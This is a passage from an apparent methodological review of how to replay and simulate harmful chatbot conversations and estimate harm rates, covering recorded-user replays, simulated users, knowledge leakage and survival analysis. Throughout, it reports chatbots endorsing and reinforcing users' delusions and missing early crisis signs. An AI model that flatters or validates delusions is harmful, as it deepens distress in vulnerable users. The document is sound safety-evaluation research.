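In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these changes improved the final answer. On average, though, replacing a message had no effect at 57.6% of the positions in a conversation, helped at 31.5% and did damage at 10.8%. Two thirds of the conversations that could be improved had more than one position where a change helped, so there was often no single turning point. How close a message was to the end of the conversation had almost no correlation with its effect (-0.005). The last bad reply before a harmful outcome is therefore not necessarily the decisive one.

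The 63.7% is probably too high an estimate of how often a single message caused the failure. The conversations were chosen because they had failed, and each had about six messages to try changing. If rerunning a failed conversation produced a better answer 10% of the time, six tries would give at least one improvement in 47% of conversations ($1-0.9^6$). Chance may have produced fewer improvements than that, because the models ran at temperature zero, where most replies repeat. But results still varied. When the team twice reran the change with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations, only 71.7% of these changes fell into the same class (better, worse or unchanged) all three times. The study compared each changed run with the original score. Replaying the same user messages unchanged would have shown how much of the improvement was due to chance.

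An investigator could apply the method to a harmful log, for example by replacing the first reply that endorsed a delusion with a neutral one and checking whether the later endorsements disappear. "Acknowledged" would be a poor replacement because it is a bad answer to someone in distress. A reply written by a clinician would be better. The control would be a replay from the same point with the recorded reply left in place.

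All of these conversations were tasks, and the method deliberately leaves out how users adapt to what the chatbot writes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real user might have written something else after a different reply. This matters less for a maths problem, because the missing details stay the same whatever the chatbot has written. In a crisis, an investigator may mostly want to know what the user decides next.

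### What a fixed user leaves out of a delusional conversation

The best estimate of how much chatbots and users influence each other comes from *The Dynamics of Delusion*, which analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people in the Stanford collection. A language model had labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then predicted each label from the earlier ones. In their model, every endorsement raises the chance of further endorsements, and its effect fades with time. For a message by either party,

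$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\sum_m \beta_m z_m,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the message endorses a delusion, $z_m$ adds up the fading effects of earlier endorsements along path $m$, and $\beta_m$ is the strength of that path. There are four paths, because each party can influence the other and itself.

| Path | Strength $\beta$ | Half-life, in messages by the influenced party | Average accumulated influence | New in a recorded-user replay? |
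|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | yes |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | yes, but from the old messages |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | no |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | no |

A user's endorsement has a strong effect on the chatbot that fades almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user starts weaker but lasts longer, and after about two messages it is larger. A model with all four paths fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. With so many messages, even a small effect would be statistically significant, so the size of the effect is more informative than its significance. An average influence of 0.38 multiplies the odds of an endorsement by about 1.5, which would raise a user's chance of endorsing the delusion in a given message from 11% to 15%, for instance. In 14.2% of user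 messages, the estimated influence was strong enough to multiply the odds by more than 2.7.

A recorded-user replay therefore captures the largest average influence, the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with itself, but not the chatbot's influence on the user. If a new model challenges the delusion at the fifth exchange, the recorded user still endorses the delusion at the sixth and seventh, and each endorsement pushes the model back towards agreeing. This can make the model look more harmful than it would have been with a user whose belief weakened.

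A replay can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. The original chatbot agreed with the user, so the log may contain no angry replies to a correction. *The Dynamics of Delusion* cites clinical work suggesting that directly contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. A real user might have argued with the new chatbot's correction, and the chatbot might have given in, but the replay doesn't test this if the log has no such replies.

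An investigator can't use these estimates to determine which error is larger in a given case. They describe which messages tend to follow which, and something outside the chat, such as a worsening manic episode, could raise the rate of endorsements by both the user and the chatbot. The researchers also modelled only the effect of endorsements. They call for work on refusals and corrections, the replies most likely to make a replay diverge from a harmful log.

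### Four ways to continue, and one to avoid

After the first reply that differs from the original, the investigator has to decide what the user sends next, as in the example of the invented user with the phone.

| Choice | The user's next message | Assumption about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | none | none |
| Continue with the recorded messages | "Thanks for agreeing. It's off now. What do I tell my sister?" | would have written this after any reply |
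| Rewrite the recorded message minimally | "I've switched it off anyway. What do I tell my sister?" | read the advice and rejected it |
| Hand over to a simulated user | perhaps "I could ring Sam, I suppose. What would I say?" | would have reacted as the stand-in does |

Stopping at the first reply that differs is the only option that doesn't require inventing part of the conversation, and it suits a control run with the same model. But it can leave very little to analyse. If the replay diverges at the third reply, the remaining 200 exchanges in the log go unused.

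Continuing with the recorded messages is reasonable for comparing models or settings on identical input. It also works while the user's requests are self-contained. The investigator should describe the result as the model's response to a fixed series of messages, not as a forecast of how the person's conversation would have gone.

Rewriting has become easier since 2021 because a language model can now adapt a whole message. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, has a model rewrite each planned user message to respond to the chatbot's actual reply while keeping the same request and every requirement. This is sensible for a task, where the request comes from the test, but in a crisis a different reply might have changed the request itself. The rewritten message in the table reads smoothly, but it has the user turn down help that they were never offered. Rewriting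 is safe when it only repairs a name or a pronoun, but a model that has to decide whether the user took the advice is simulating the user, though with very little freedom.

A simulated user can take over after the first reply that differs, which makes the choice of what the user says next explicit. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a simulator takes over real conversations at an early, middle or late point, and the researchers compare its messages with what the real user wrote next. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) does something similar with recorded sessions of people working with coding agents. Such checks are useful, but they can't confirm how the user would have responded to a different reply, because the record contains only their response to the original.

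Another option is to keep the old reply whenever the new one strays too far. *Tokengeist* (2026), a method for tracing what influences an AI agent's replies, does this with conversations in which the agent uses software tools. Whenever the record contains a tool call, the model gets up to eight attempts to produce a matching one. If none matches, the recorded call stays in the conversation, marked as not written by the model, so the user's messages always fit. This works well for tracing influences, but it would badly inflate an estimate of how often harm recurs. If a chatbot endorses a delusion in 20% of its replies, at least one of eight attempts will do so 83% of the time, and the procedure would keep that one. The old replies may also affect the new ones. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of tool use, warns that models can pick up the style of a fixed history and that this inflates their later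 scores. In a harmful log, the model would be picking up the harmful pattern.

### Finding the divergence point and reporting it

The rule for detecting a divergence has to exist before the first run, for the same reason as the definition of harm. It should cover both the wording of the next message and the position the chatbot takes. The investigator first lists the matters on which a different answer could change what this user did next, such as whether the belief is true, whether to carry out a plan and whether to involve other people. The divergence point is then the first new reply after which at least one of these holds:

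- The next recorded message no longer fits. It ignores a direct question in a way that makes no sense, contradicts something already established in the new conversation, or takes for granted something the chatbot never wrote. Peart and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 nearly the same criteria.
- The new reply takes a different position from the recorded one on a listed matter, even if the next message still reads naturally.

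The check on the chatbot's position is necessary because a message such as "What can I make with pasta and an egg?" would make sense after almost any reply, even if a user whom the chatbot had just told to go to hospital might not have sent it.

A language model can apply the rule to every reply, and people can check a sample of both flagged and unflagged ones. The investigator can test the check on wording by running it on the original log, where every message really was the user's answer to the reply before it. The check may still flag some messages there, because people often ignore questions and change the subject. If it flags 4% of messages in the original and 10% in the replays, about 6 percentage points come from the changed replies.

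The valid part of a replay runs through the first reply that differs. A replay that diverges at its 12th reply has 12 valid exchanges, because the user's 12th message still followed from what came before. A report should give the median number of valid exchanges, the share of replays still valid after, say, 10, 50 and 100 exchanges, and what the investigator did at the divergence point. It should also report results from before and after that point separately.

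Leaving out the replays that diverged would bias the result badly. A replay stays valid only while the chatbot behaves much as it did in the harmful original, so those that stay valid are the most likely to end the same way. Suppose an investigator runs 100 replays, and in 70 of them the chatbot challenges the user early on and the replay diverges. Of the 30 that stay valid, 27 reach the harmful outcome. That is 90% of the valid replays, but only 27 of the full 100 are known to have ended badly.

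With $N$ replays, of which $h$ reach the harmful outcome before diverging and $d$ diverge before reaching it, the share that would have ended badly with the real user lies between

$$\frac{h}{N}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{h+d}{N},$$

apart from sampling error, and provided the recorded messages were a fair guide to the user up to the divergence. In the example, that is anywhere from 27% to 97%. More replays would not narrow the range, because its width depends on what the user would have done in the 70 conversations that took another course.

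## Standing in for the user with a model or an actor

In the example of 100 replays, 70 diverged from the recorded conversation before anything harmful had happened, and the log has no record of how the real user would have continued. A simulated-user replay continues those 70 with a stand-in writing the user's messages. This narrows the range of 27% to 97% to a single figure, but only because the investigator has supplied the missing behaviour, so the figure's accuracy is limited by how closely the stand-in matches the real user.

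### Building a user from a case

A simulated user is usually a language model playing the user's part. The investigator gives the model a written profile of the person and passes it the tested chatbot's replies as if a user had sent them. The model's responses then go to the tested chatbot as the next user messages.

The profile has to cover what the user knows and wants, how they write, how they react to agreement and correction, and when they leave the conversation. Suppose the conversation with the invented user who wondered about the neighbour's porch light ran to 300 exchanges, and by the end the user no longer left the house. If an investigator wants to restart it after the 20th exchange, the profile will look very different depending on how much of the log goes into it.

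| Part of the profile | From the first 20 exchanges | From the whole log |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | lives alone, works nights, has seen the light flicker four times | the same, and stops going out in March |
| Belief | suspects that the flickering is deliberate | is certain that the neighbour is spying |
| Goal | to find out why the light flickers | to collect proof of the spying |
| Writing style | short messages, often just "ok" or "and then?" | long messages, many words in capitals |
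| Reaction to correction | has accepted one ordinary explanation and doubted another | rejects every ordinary explanation |
| Leaving | goes to bed after 10 or 15 messages | carries on until morning |

The stand-in also needs a rule for when to reveal things. Language models playing users tend to volunteer everything in their profile, whereas people often hold back until someone asks. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes a "disclosure gate", which releases information depending on how the chatbot behaves. The porch-light user, for example, might mention working nights only if the chatbot asks about sleep. The investigator can measure the gate's effect by switching it off and leaving everything else unchanged. GPT-5.5 did far better in Peart and colleagues' test when all the warning signs came in one message, so a stand-in that recites its whole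 profile at once could make a chatbot look far safer than it is.

Most studies use conversations of a fixed length. This gives every chatbot the same opportunity to fail, but it also keeps the stand-in talking after a good reply that might have persuaded a real user to close the chat and ring a friend. In a replay, the stand-in should be able to leave, and the investigator should record how often it does.

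### How the ending leaks into the profile

Every entry in the table's last column is true of the real user, but only because that user spent 300 exchanges with a chatbot that agreed. A stand-in built from the whole log starts the replay already certain about the spying, so it will argue with a chatbot that might have changed the real user's mind at the 21st exchange.

Bayes's rule shows how large the bias can be. Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $u$ a possible next user message and $H=1$ the harmful outcome. A fair stand-in draws its message from $P(u \mid h)$. One that knows how the story ended, and imitates the person perfectly in the light of that knowledge, draws from

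$$P(u \mid h, H=1)=P(u \mid h)\,\frac{P(H=1 \mid h,u)}{P(H=1 \mid h)}.$$

A stand-in that knows the conversation ended in harm favors each message in proportion to how much it raises the chance of harm. Suppose the chatbot has just offered an ordinary explanation for the light, and the real user had a 30% chance of arguing and a 70% chance of letting it go. If conversations end in harm 40% of the time after an argument and 5% of the time otherwise, the true rate of harm is $0.30\times0.40+0.70\times0.05=15.5\%$. The stand-in argues with probability $0.12/0.155$, or 77%, which raises the rate to about 32%. Knowing the ending has roughly doubled the rate by changing one message, and it can raise the rate again at every later message.

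Withholding information from the stand-in is safer than telling it to ignore what it knows, which is a weak remedy. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, uses the term "knowledge leakage" for cases in which facts that the described person couldn't know affect the simulated answer. The researchers told personas that they had never heard of certain real items, then asked whether they knew them. The personas said no to all 96 questions. The researchers warn against relying on such denials, because the model that writes them may still be leaking the knowledge. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personal assistants, gives its simulated user no access to the preferences that the assistant is supposed to discover.

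Withholding the end of the log doesn't help if the stand-in model was trained on accounts of the case, as it might have been with Brooks's. The investigator can change the names and the subject of the user's theory, or use a model trained before the news coverage. Running the replay with both the early profile and the one from the whole log is also useful, because the difference between the two rates shows roughly how much the ending matters.

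A profile based on only the first 20 exchanges may contain little about the person. Starting the replay later gives a fuller profile, but by then the original chatbot has had more influence on the user.

### Users who get worse on schedule

Most published tests simulate an invented type of user rather than a particular person. They differ in how much that user's decline depends on the chatbot.

Paech's *Spiral-Bench* (2025), the test that Kirgis and colleagues reused, simulates a user who reacts to the chatbot's replies. Its 30 opening messages range from manic ideas to home-made theories, and each starts a conversation of 20 exchanges. Kimi K2 plays the user, a "seeker" described as "open-minded, curious, and suggestible" in a passage quoted in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026). GPT-5 grades the chatbot's replies. In the first results, which The Decoder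 reported in *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, GPT-5 scored highest for safety, with 87 out of 100, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored lowest, with 22.4.

Because the seeker reads each reply, a chatbot that pushes back early can change the rest of the conversation. But the seeker is instructed to be suggestible, so the scores describe what happens to a very trusting person. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had calibrated the seeker on real conversations. In one of their conversations, the seeker eventually agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting from the ambulance and the hospital, and GPT-5 replied without treating this as odd.

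Hua's test from the same month, which *DelusionEval* lists among its predecessors, used nine personas with symptoms of psychosis. Three believed they had made scientific discoveries, three were absorbed by the idea that reality is a simulation, and three had other delusions. Grok 4 played all of them, sending 12 messages to each of 11 models, and also graded the replies. Its instructions specified how the user should deteriorate from message to message, so the simulated users could respond to what the chatbot wrote but would get worse regardless.

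The two tests gave sharply different results for Claude Sonnet 4, which did well with Hua's users but scored below GPT-4o on Spiral-Bench. Hua guessed that the personas gave the model more to notice, because they had lost jobs or marriages and were drifting away from their families, while Spiral-Bench's seeker was mostly curious. In a quick check, having Kimi K2 play the personas instead of Grok made no obvious difference, which suggests that the character mattered rather than the model playing it. Someone replaying a real case faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because the same chatbot could look safe with one reasonable portrayal of the person and dangerous with another.

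Readers of Hua's transcripts also objected that the simulated users didn't write like people. The simulated users always wrote several faultless sentences, while real people in such conversations often send just "yes" or "okay", and the length of their messages varies much more. Measurements from ordinary conversations support the objection, though it isn't decisive, since some people do paste in a long manifesto.

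In the largest of these studies, the simulated users couldn't react to what the chatbot said. For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, published in November 2025, Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok and colleagues at MIT collected 18 reported cases of harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarised each case as the chatbot's behaviour and its outcome. It then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. For every scenario, it wrote the user's messages in advance, following clinical descriptions of how the condition progresses. The team sent these messages to four models and obtained 157,054 exchanges.

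The design therefore has the same weakness as sending a real user's recorded messages. In one scenario, a child thanks the chatbot for remembering her puppy's name, whether or not the tested model ever mentioned it. A user whose script leads to violence will reach violence even if every reply was excellent. The study can show how models respond to a given stage of a crisis, but not how often a chatbot would have driven someone from one stage to the next. The differences between models' responses were large. On average across the six conditions, GPT-5 improved the situation in 86.7% of replies, and Euryale, a model popular for role-play, did so in 25.8%.

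This matters because the models often missed the early signs of a crisis. Excluding neutral replies, the share of replies that improved matters rose from 52.1% at the first stage to 65.4% at the fourth, then fell to 49.3% at a fifth stage that only the homicide scenarios had. If the user had been able to react, a better reply at the first stage might have prevented the later stages. The grader, GPT-5-mini, also received a description of the scenario that included the expected outcome. The team, however, set out to explore possible failures rather than recreate the 18 incidents.

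*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), another test of delusions, also schedules the user's decline by turn number. Early delusional ideas appear in turns 4 to 6, and the belief hardens into grandiosity in turns 7 to 9. Aquilina and colleagues also used phases, but they isolated the effect of a delusional belief by running 16-turn conversations with the same instructions about distress, once with the belief added and once without. A schedule suits that kind of comparison but not an estimate of how often a conversation ends badly, because the schedule partly determines the outcome.

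Weilnhammer and colleagues went further and told their simulated users to look for failures. Each user combined one of five vulnerabilities, such as mania or insecure attachment, with one of six aims, such as getting help with a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and planned messages that fit the profile and were likely to make the chatbot fail. Simulated users who were psychologically healthy but had the same six aims drew out much less concerning behaviour, so the vulnerability matters. Still, few real users try to make a chatbot fail, so a rate from such a test shouldn't be read as the rate for real users.

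### How simulated users differ from real ones

The best comparisons of simulated users with real people involve everyday tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 airline and shop tasks. The customer-service agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customers and in up to 77.8% when models did.

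The simulated customers made the conversation easy by giving all the details at once and seldom losing patience. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. On an index of overall resemblance, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another.

Replacing one simulator model with another can change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the shop's agent and tried four models as the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Many studies choose a simulator without discussing the choice.

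They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, which they grouped by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of the first gap comes from the selection effect seen in *DelusionEval*, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Selection does not explain the second gap well. The simulated customers also predicted success less accurately for some people than for others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

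A detailed profile helps, at least with style. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people did maths problems or wrote documents with a chatbot. Giving the simulated user a profile of the real one raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the chatbots from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. However, GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the whole real conversation. A user may have been curt because the tutor was bad, and a curt stand-in could then give the same low rating because of its profile rather than the tutoring. The gain may be smaller when the profile comes only from the start of a conversation.

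*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations in a framework called realsim. Its method is useful for replays because it compares how often simulated and real users complain, mention relatives or make spelling mistakes, for example, rather than whether one conversation looks real. Most of the simulated users gave far more praise than people did and revealed more about themselves. Giving the model a persona suited to the task widened the gap in self-disclosure. For GPT-5.2, the distance from real users on this measure rose from 58.0 to 91.5.

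The same two studies show how far off the length of messages can be.

| Who wrote the user's messages | Task | Average words per message |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | mixed, Liu and colleagues | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 as "a human user" | mixed, Liu and colleagues | 131 |
| GPT-5.2 with a persona suited to the task | mixed, Liu and colleagues | 300 |
| UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages | mixed, Liu and colleagues | 12 |
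| Real people | maths, Dou and colleagues | 16 |
| GPT-4o without a profile | maths, Dou and colleagues | 90 |
| GPT-4o with a profile | maths, Dou and colleagues | 24 |

UserLM came closest to real people on most of Liu and colleagues' measures, though some of the test conversations came from the collection it was trained on. It did badly on Zhou and colleagues' tasks because it had trouble following complicated instructions about whom to play. A model that writes like real users may therefore not be able to stay in character as a specific person.

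Simulated users make a chatbot look better in a shop, because a cooperative customer makes the agent's job easier. In a crisis, their cooperation can make it look better or worse. A stand-in that readily accepts advice to call a doctor makes the chatbot look safer than it would be with someone who refuses, but one that readily accepts a theory about surveillance makes it look more dangerous. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical or open-ended conversations, and the direction of the error is the first thing likely to change.

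### Evidence from people in distress

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between simulated users and real people who were delusional or suicidal while talking to a chatbot. Liu and colleagues selected conversations in which the user was pursuing a single task, and only 62 of them are about mental health. Other studies come closer to this comparison but test something else.

Several studies asked clinicians whether the messages seemed real. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate 488 exchanges on a scale where 5 means the exchange reads as genuine. The average was 4.15, and the clinicians called only 1% clearly artificial. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, warns against concluding much from such ratings. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot, and it isn't clear what the simulated conversations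 should resemble. Rating single exchanges also can't show whether a simulated user gives in too often over a whole conversation.

Other studies check that the stand-in follows its instructions. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), simulated patients matched their assigned profiles perfectly on age, smoking status, stage of recovery and other traits. This suggests that the model can play an assigned role, but a stand-in can follow a mistaken profile just as closely.

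Two studies did use real people's words. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built simulated users from people's old Reddit posts. Each simulated user's language resembled that of its own person (scores of 0.75 to 0.80) more than that of a random person (0.61 to 0.70). The study had no chatbot conversations by the same people, so it could check vocabulary but not decisions. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) built a simulated help-seeker from counselling transcripts and compared its messages with what the client really wrote next and with messages simulated for someone else. This is the right kind of test, but the clients in those transcripts were talking to a human counsellor, not a chatbot.

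The Stanford logs are the obvious material for doing the same with chatbots. Moore and colleagues found pseudoscientific theories in nine of the 19 participants' logs and discussions of AI sentience in nine. Fewer participants felt watched or believed they had supernatural powers. Nineteen people are too few to represent everyone at risk, but enough to show whether a stand-in concedes far more easily than they did. Until someone does this, results from simulated users in distress, including those in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, depend on an untested assumption about how such people react.

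### Testing a stand-in on the rest of the log

An investigator with a single long log can still run a modest test of their own.

1. Choose the starting point, and have someone who has not read the rest write the profile from the messages before it.
2. Take the recorded conversation up to a later chatbot reply, and have the stand-in write the user's next message several times. Repeat this at many points.
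3. Label the real and simulated messages in the same way: whether the user accepts, disputes or ignores what the chatbot wrote, reveals a risk, mentions another person or leaves.
4. Do the same with a stand-in built for a different person, as a baseline.
5. Run the replay itself with several stand-ins that pass.

The real user's messages after the starting point are *held out*, meaning the profile contains nothing from them. In step 2, however, the stand-in reads the recorded history up to each point, as the real user had.

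The difference between two sets of labels can be expressed as the *total variation distance*, which Liu and colleagues also use. If $p_i$ is the share of real messages with label $i$ and $q_i$ the share of simulated ones,

$$d=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|.$$

Suppose that when the chatbot questioned the belief, the real user accepted the challenge 20% of the time, argued 50% of the time and changed the subject 30% of the time. The stand-in accepts it 60% of the time, argues 25% and changes the subject 15%. The distance between the two is $\frac{1}{2}(0.40+0.25+0.15)=0.40$, so 40% of the stand-in's reactions would have to change to match the real user's. Because the stand-in accepts the challenge three times as often as the real user did, a replay with it would make almost any chatbot that pushes back look effective.

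This test is weakest at checking how the stand-in reacts to correction, which is what the replay needs it to check. The original chatbot mostly agreed, so it may have contradicted the user only a few times. The investigator should look for every moment when anyone contradicted the user, including places where the user reports an argument with a relative or pastes in another chatbot's opinion. Brooks's log would have had at least the aftermath of Gemini's verdict. If there are no such moments, the stand-in's reaction to correction is a guess, and it is best to run a yielding version and a stubborn version and report both.

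A profile that fails the test can be hard to repair. After Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the faults they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Anyone who adjusts a stand-in should therefore use one part of the held-out messages to adjust it and another to do the final check.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) recommends checking separately whether a simulator suits its intended purpose, as well as checking its behaviour. For a replay, that means having the stand-in and the original model, if it is still available, continue the conversation from the starting point. If the stand-in calmly closes the chat within ten exchanges in every run, although the real conversation went on for another 280, there is probably a fault in the stand-in or the rebuilt service. A less extreme mismatch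 proves little, because the real conversation could have gone differently.

The last step, using several stand-ins, shows how much the result depends on which one is chosen. Suppose four stand-ins run 50 conversations each, and 20%, 34%, 46% and 60% reach the harmful outcome. Pooling all 200 gives 40% with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, which understates the uncertainty. Chance alone would give the four rates a standard deviation of about 7 points, but their actual standard deviation is 17. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how the user would behave, and running more conversations with the same four stand-ins would not reduce it. A report should give all four rates, or at least the range from 20% to 60%.

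Even that range may be too narrow, because the stand-ins are all language models. If all of them are too agreeable, their results will match and still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues write that agreement among simulators can raise confidence that a result isn't tied to one model or prompt, but can't replace a check with people.

### People playing the part

A human role-player avoids some of these faults. People write short messages, make typing errors, get bored and notice when a reply is strange. The researcher who played Lee for Nicholls and colleagues kept up the role for 116 turns. But role-players still have to imagine the user's state of mind, and someone who knows how the case ended will steer towards that ending, just as a badly informed model would. It is best to recruit people who haven't heard of the case and give them only the early profile. The people in Zhou and colleagues' comparison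 were also playing a part, as customers with an assigned errand, so even that study doesn't show how people behave when they have something of their own at stake.

Time is the main obstacle to having a person play the user. Participants in Dou and colleagues' study took more than 20 minutes to complete about seven exchanges. At two and a half minutes per exchange, a 300-exchange conversation would take over 12 hours, and replaying it 100 times would take one person more than seven months of full-time work. In the same study, a simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with more than five dollars for one with a human participant.

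Vulnerable people would react most realistically, but no investigator can ethically ask them to take part. Measuring how often a chatbot makes a suicidal person worse would require letting it happen. A clinician watching the session would have to step in as soon as the conversation turned dangerous, which would protect the participant but also keep the study from observing the outcome it was meant to measure. *PAIR-SAFE* cites the ethical risks of putting patients in direct contact with language models as a reason for simulating patients.

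People who have recovered could help more safely by reading simulated messages and judging whether they would have written anything similar. If the original user is alive and willing, their opinion of the stand-in is useful but not conclusive, because someone who now knows that the discovery was false may underestimate how hard they would have defended it.

Role-players are most useful in small numbers, alongside simulators. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard cases. In a replay, the investigator could pick a dozen points where the simulators' replies differed most and have several people who don't know the ending continue from each. If nearly all of them argue where the simulated users gave in, the investigator should rebuild the simulators before using any rate based on them.

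## Estimating a rate over whole conversations

With a stand-in for the user, an investigator can run a conversation to its end many times and count how often it goes wrong. The *trajectory rate* is the share of complete conversations that reach the defined harmful outcome. It depends on the model, on how the user behaves and on where the conversations start. Let $w(s)$ be the weight the investigator gives to starting point $s$, let $P_\pi$ be the probabilities that the rule $\pi$ assigns to the user's messages, and let $P_M$ be the model's probabilities for its replies. Then

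$$q(M,\pi,w)=\sum_s w(s)\sum_{c} H(c)\prod_k P_\pi(u_k\mid h_k)\,P_M(r_k\mid h_k,u_k),$$

where $c$ runs over every conversation that could follow from $s$, and $H(c)$ is 1 if that conversation ends in harm. The rule $\pi$ also covers when the user leaves and the maximum length. Nobody can add up all possible conversations, so the investigator runs a sample and counts. But if $M$, $\pi$ or $w$ is missing, there is nothing for the sample to estimate.

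For AI agents, *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) defines the probability of a whole course of events given the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the environment. It treats the environment's responses as fixed once the model has acted, so all the randomness comes from the model. That is reasonable for a file system, but a chatbot user can answer the same reply in many ways.

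In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the user's behaviour matters. GPT-5.2 played 50 invented patients, each of whom talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 rounds. In one version, the patient followed a planned path of rising distress whatever the chatbot replied. In the other, the patient looked for a weak point in each reply and pressed on it. A conversation ended when the chatbot crossed a boundary, most often by promising that everything would be fine.

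Almost the same share of conversations failed in both versions, 87.3% and 88%. But in those conversations, the chatbot lasted an average of 9.21 rounds with the planned path and only 4.64 with the probing patient. If the limit had been five rounds instead of 20, the two trajectory rates would probably have been far apart.

The exact wording of the first message can matter too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewordings of a request could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

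### Why a rate per reply does not convert into a rate per conversation

Testing single replies takes much less computation than testing whole conversations, so one option is to measure the chance of harm per reply and use it to calculate the chance over a conversation. The simplest calculation assumes that every reply has the same chance $p$ of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful reply in $n$ is then $1-(1-p)^n$, which is about 78% for 300 replies at 0.5% each.

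Now suppose 10% of conversations have a 5% chance of harm per reply and the rest have none. The average chance at the first reply is still 0.5%. Nearly every conversation in the risky group ends in harm and none of the others does, so the trajectory rate is about 10%. An investigator who has tested only first replies can't tell whether the trajectory rate is 78% or 10%.

When the chance differs between conversations but stays constant within each, the formula never gives too low a figure:

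$$E\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]\le 1-(1-E[p])^n.$$

A conversation can go wrong only once under this definition, so a very risky conversation raises the average chance per reply a lot but adds at most one harmful outcome.

The formula can also give a figure that is far too low if the risk grows as a conversation continues. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% for each of the first 100 replies, 0.5% for each of the next 100 and 2% for each of the last 100. About 93% of conversations will contain a harmful reply, but extrapolating from the first reply gives 26%. Such growth is plausible, since longer histories raised the rate of delusional behaviour in *DelusionEval*.

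A large experiment with AI agents illustrates how wrong the shortcut can be. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave eight models a written version of the marshmallow test, in which a child who resists eating one sweet gets a second. At each of 20 steps, the model could wait or take the smaller reward, which ended the run. In 6.2% of runs, it took the reward at the first step. If that chance had stayed the same at every step, about 72% of the 84,540 runs would have ended early, but only about one in six did.

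The runs also differed greatly in risk. The researchers told some models to play a child, which made the odds of giving in at any step 8.65 times as high as for an adult. Runs like these presumably failed early, leaving mostly lower-risk runs. The pattern of risk over a run also varied by model. GPT-4o-mini's risk was low and nearly flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was highest at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B's had a second peak late in the run. The task has little in common with a mental health crisis, but the risk at each step compounds in the same way.

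### How the risk changes along a conversation

Statisticians have a set of methods for this, called *survival analysis*, which they developed to study how long patients live or machines last. The central quantity is the *hazard* $\lambda_t$, the chance that the harmful outcome happens at exchange $t$ if it has not happened before. The trajectory rate by exchange $n$ is then

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-\lambda_t),$$

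which reduces to the shortcut only if the hazard is constant. The simplest estimate of $\lambda_t$ is the number of conversations that go wrong at exchange $t$ divided by the number still running just before it. Multiplying these estimates together as in the formula gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses it for the first unsafe reply in dialogues of up to ten turns. *TAF-MED* (2026), a test with users who say they intend to treat themselves, similarly reports how often an unsafe second or third reply follows safe ones.

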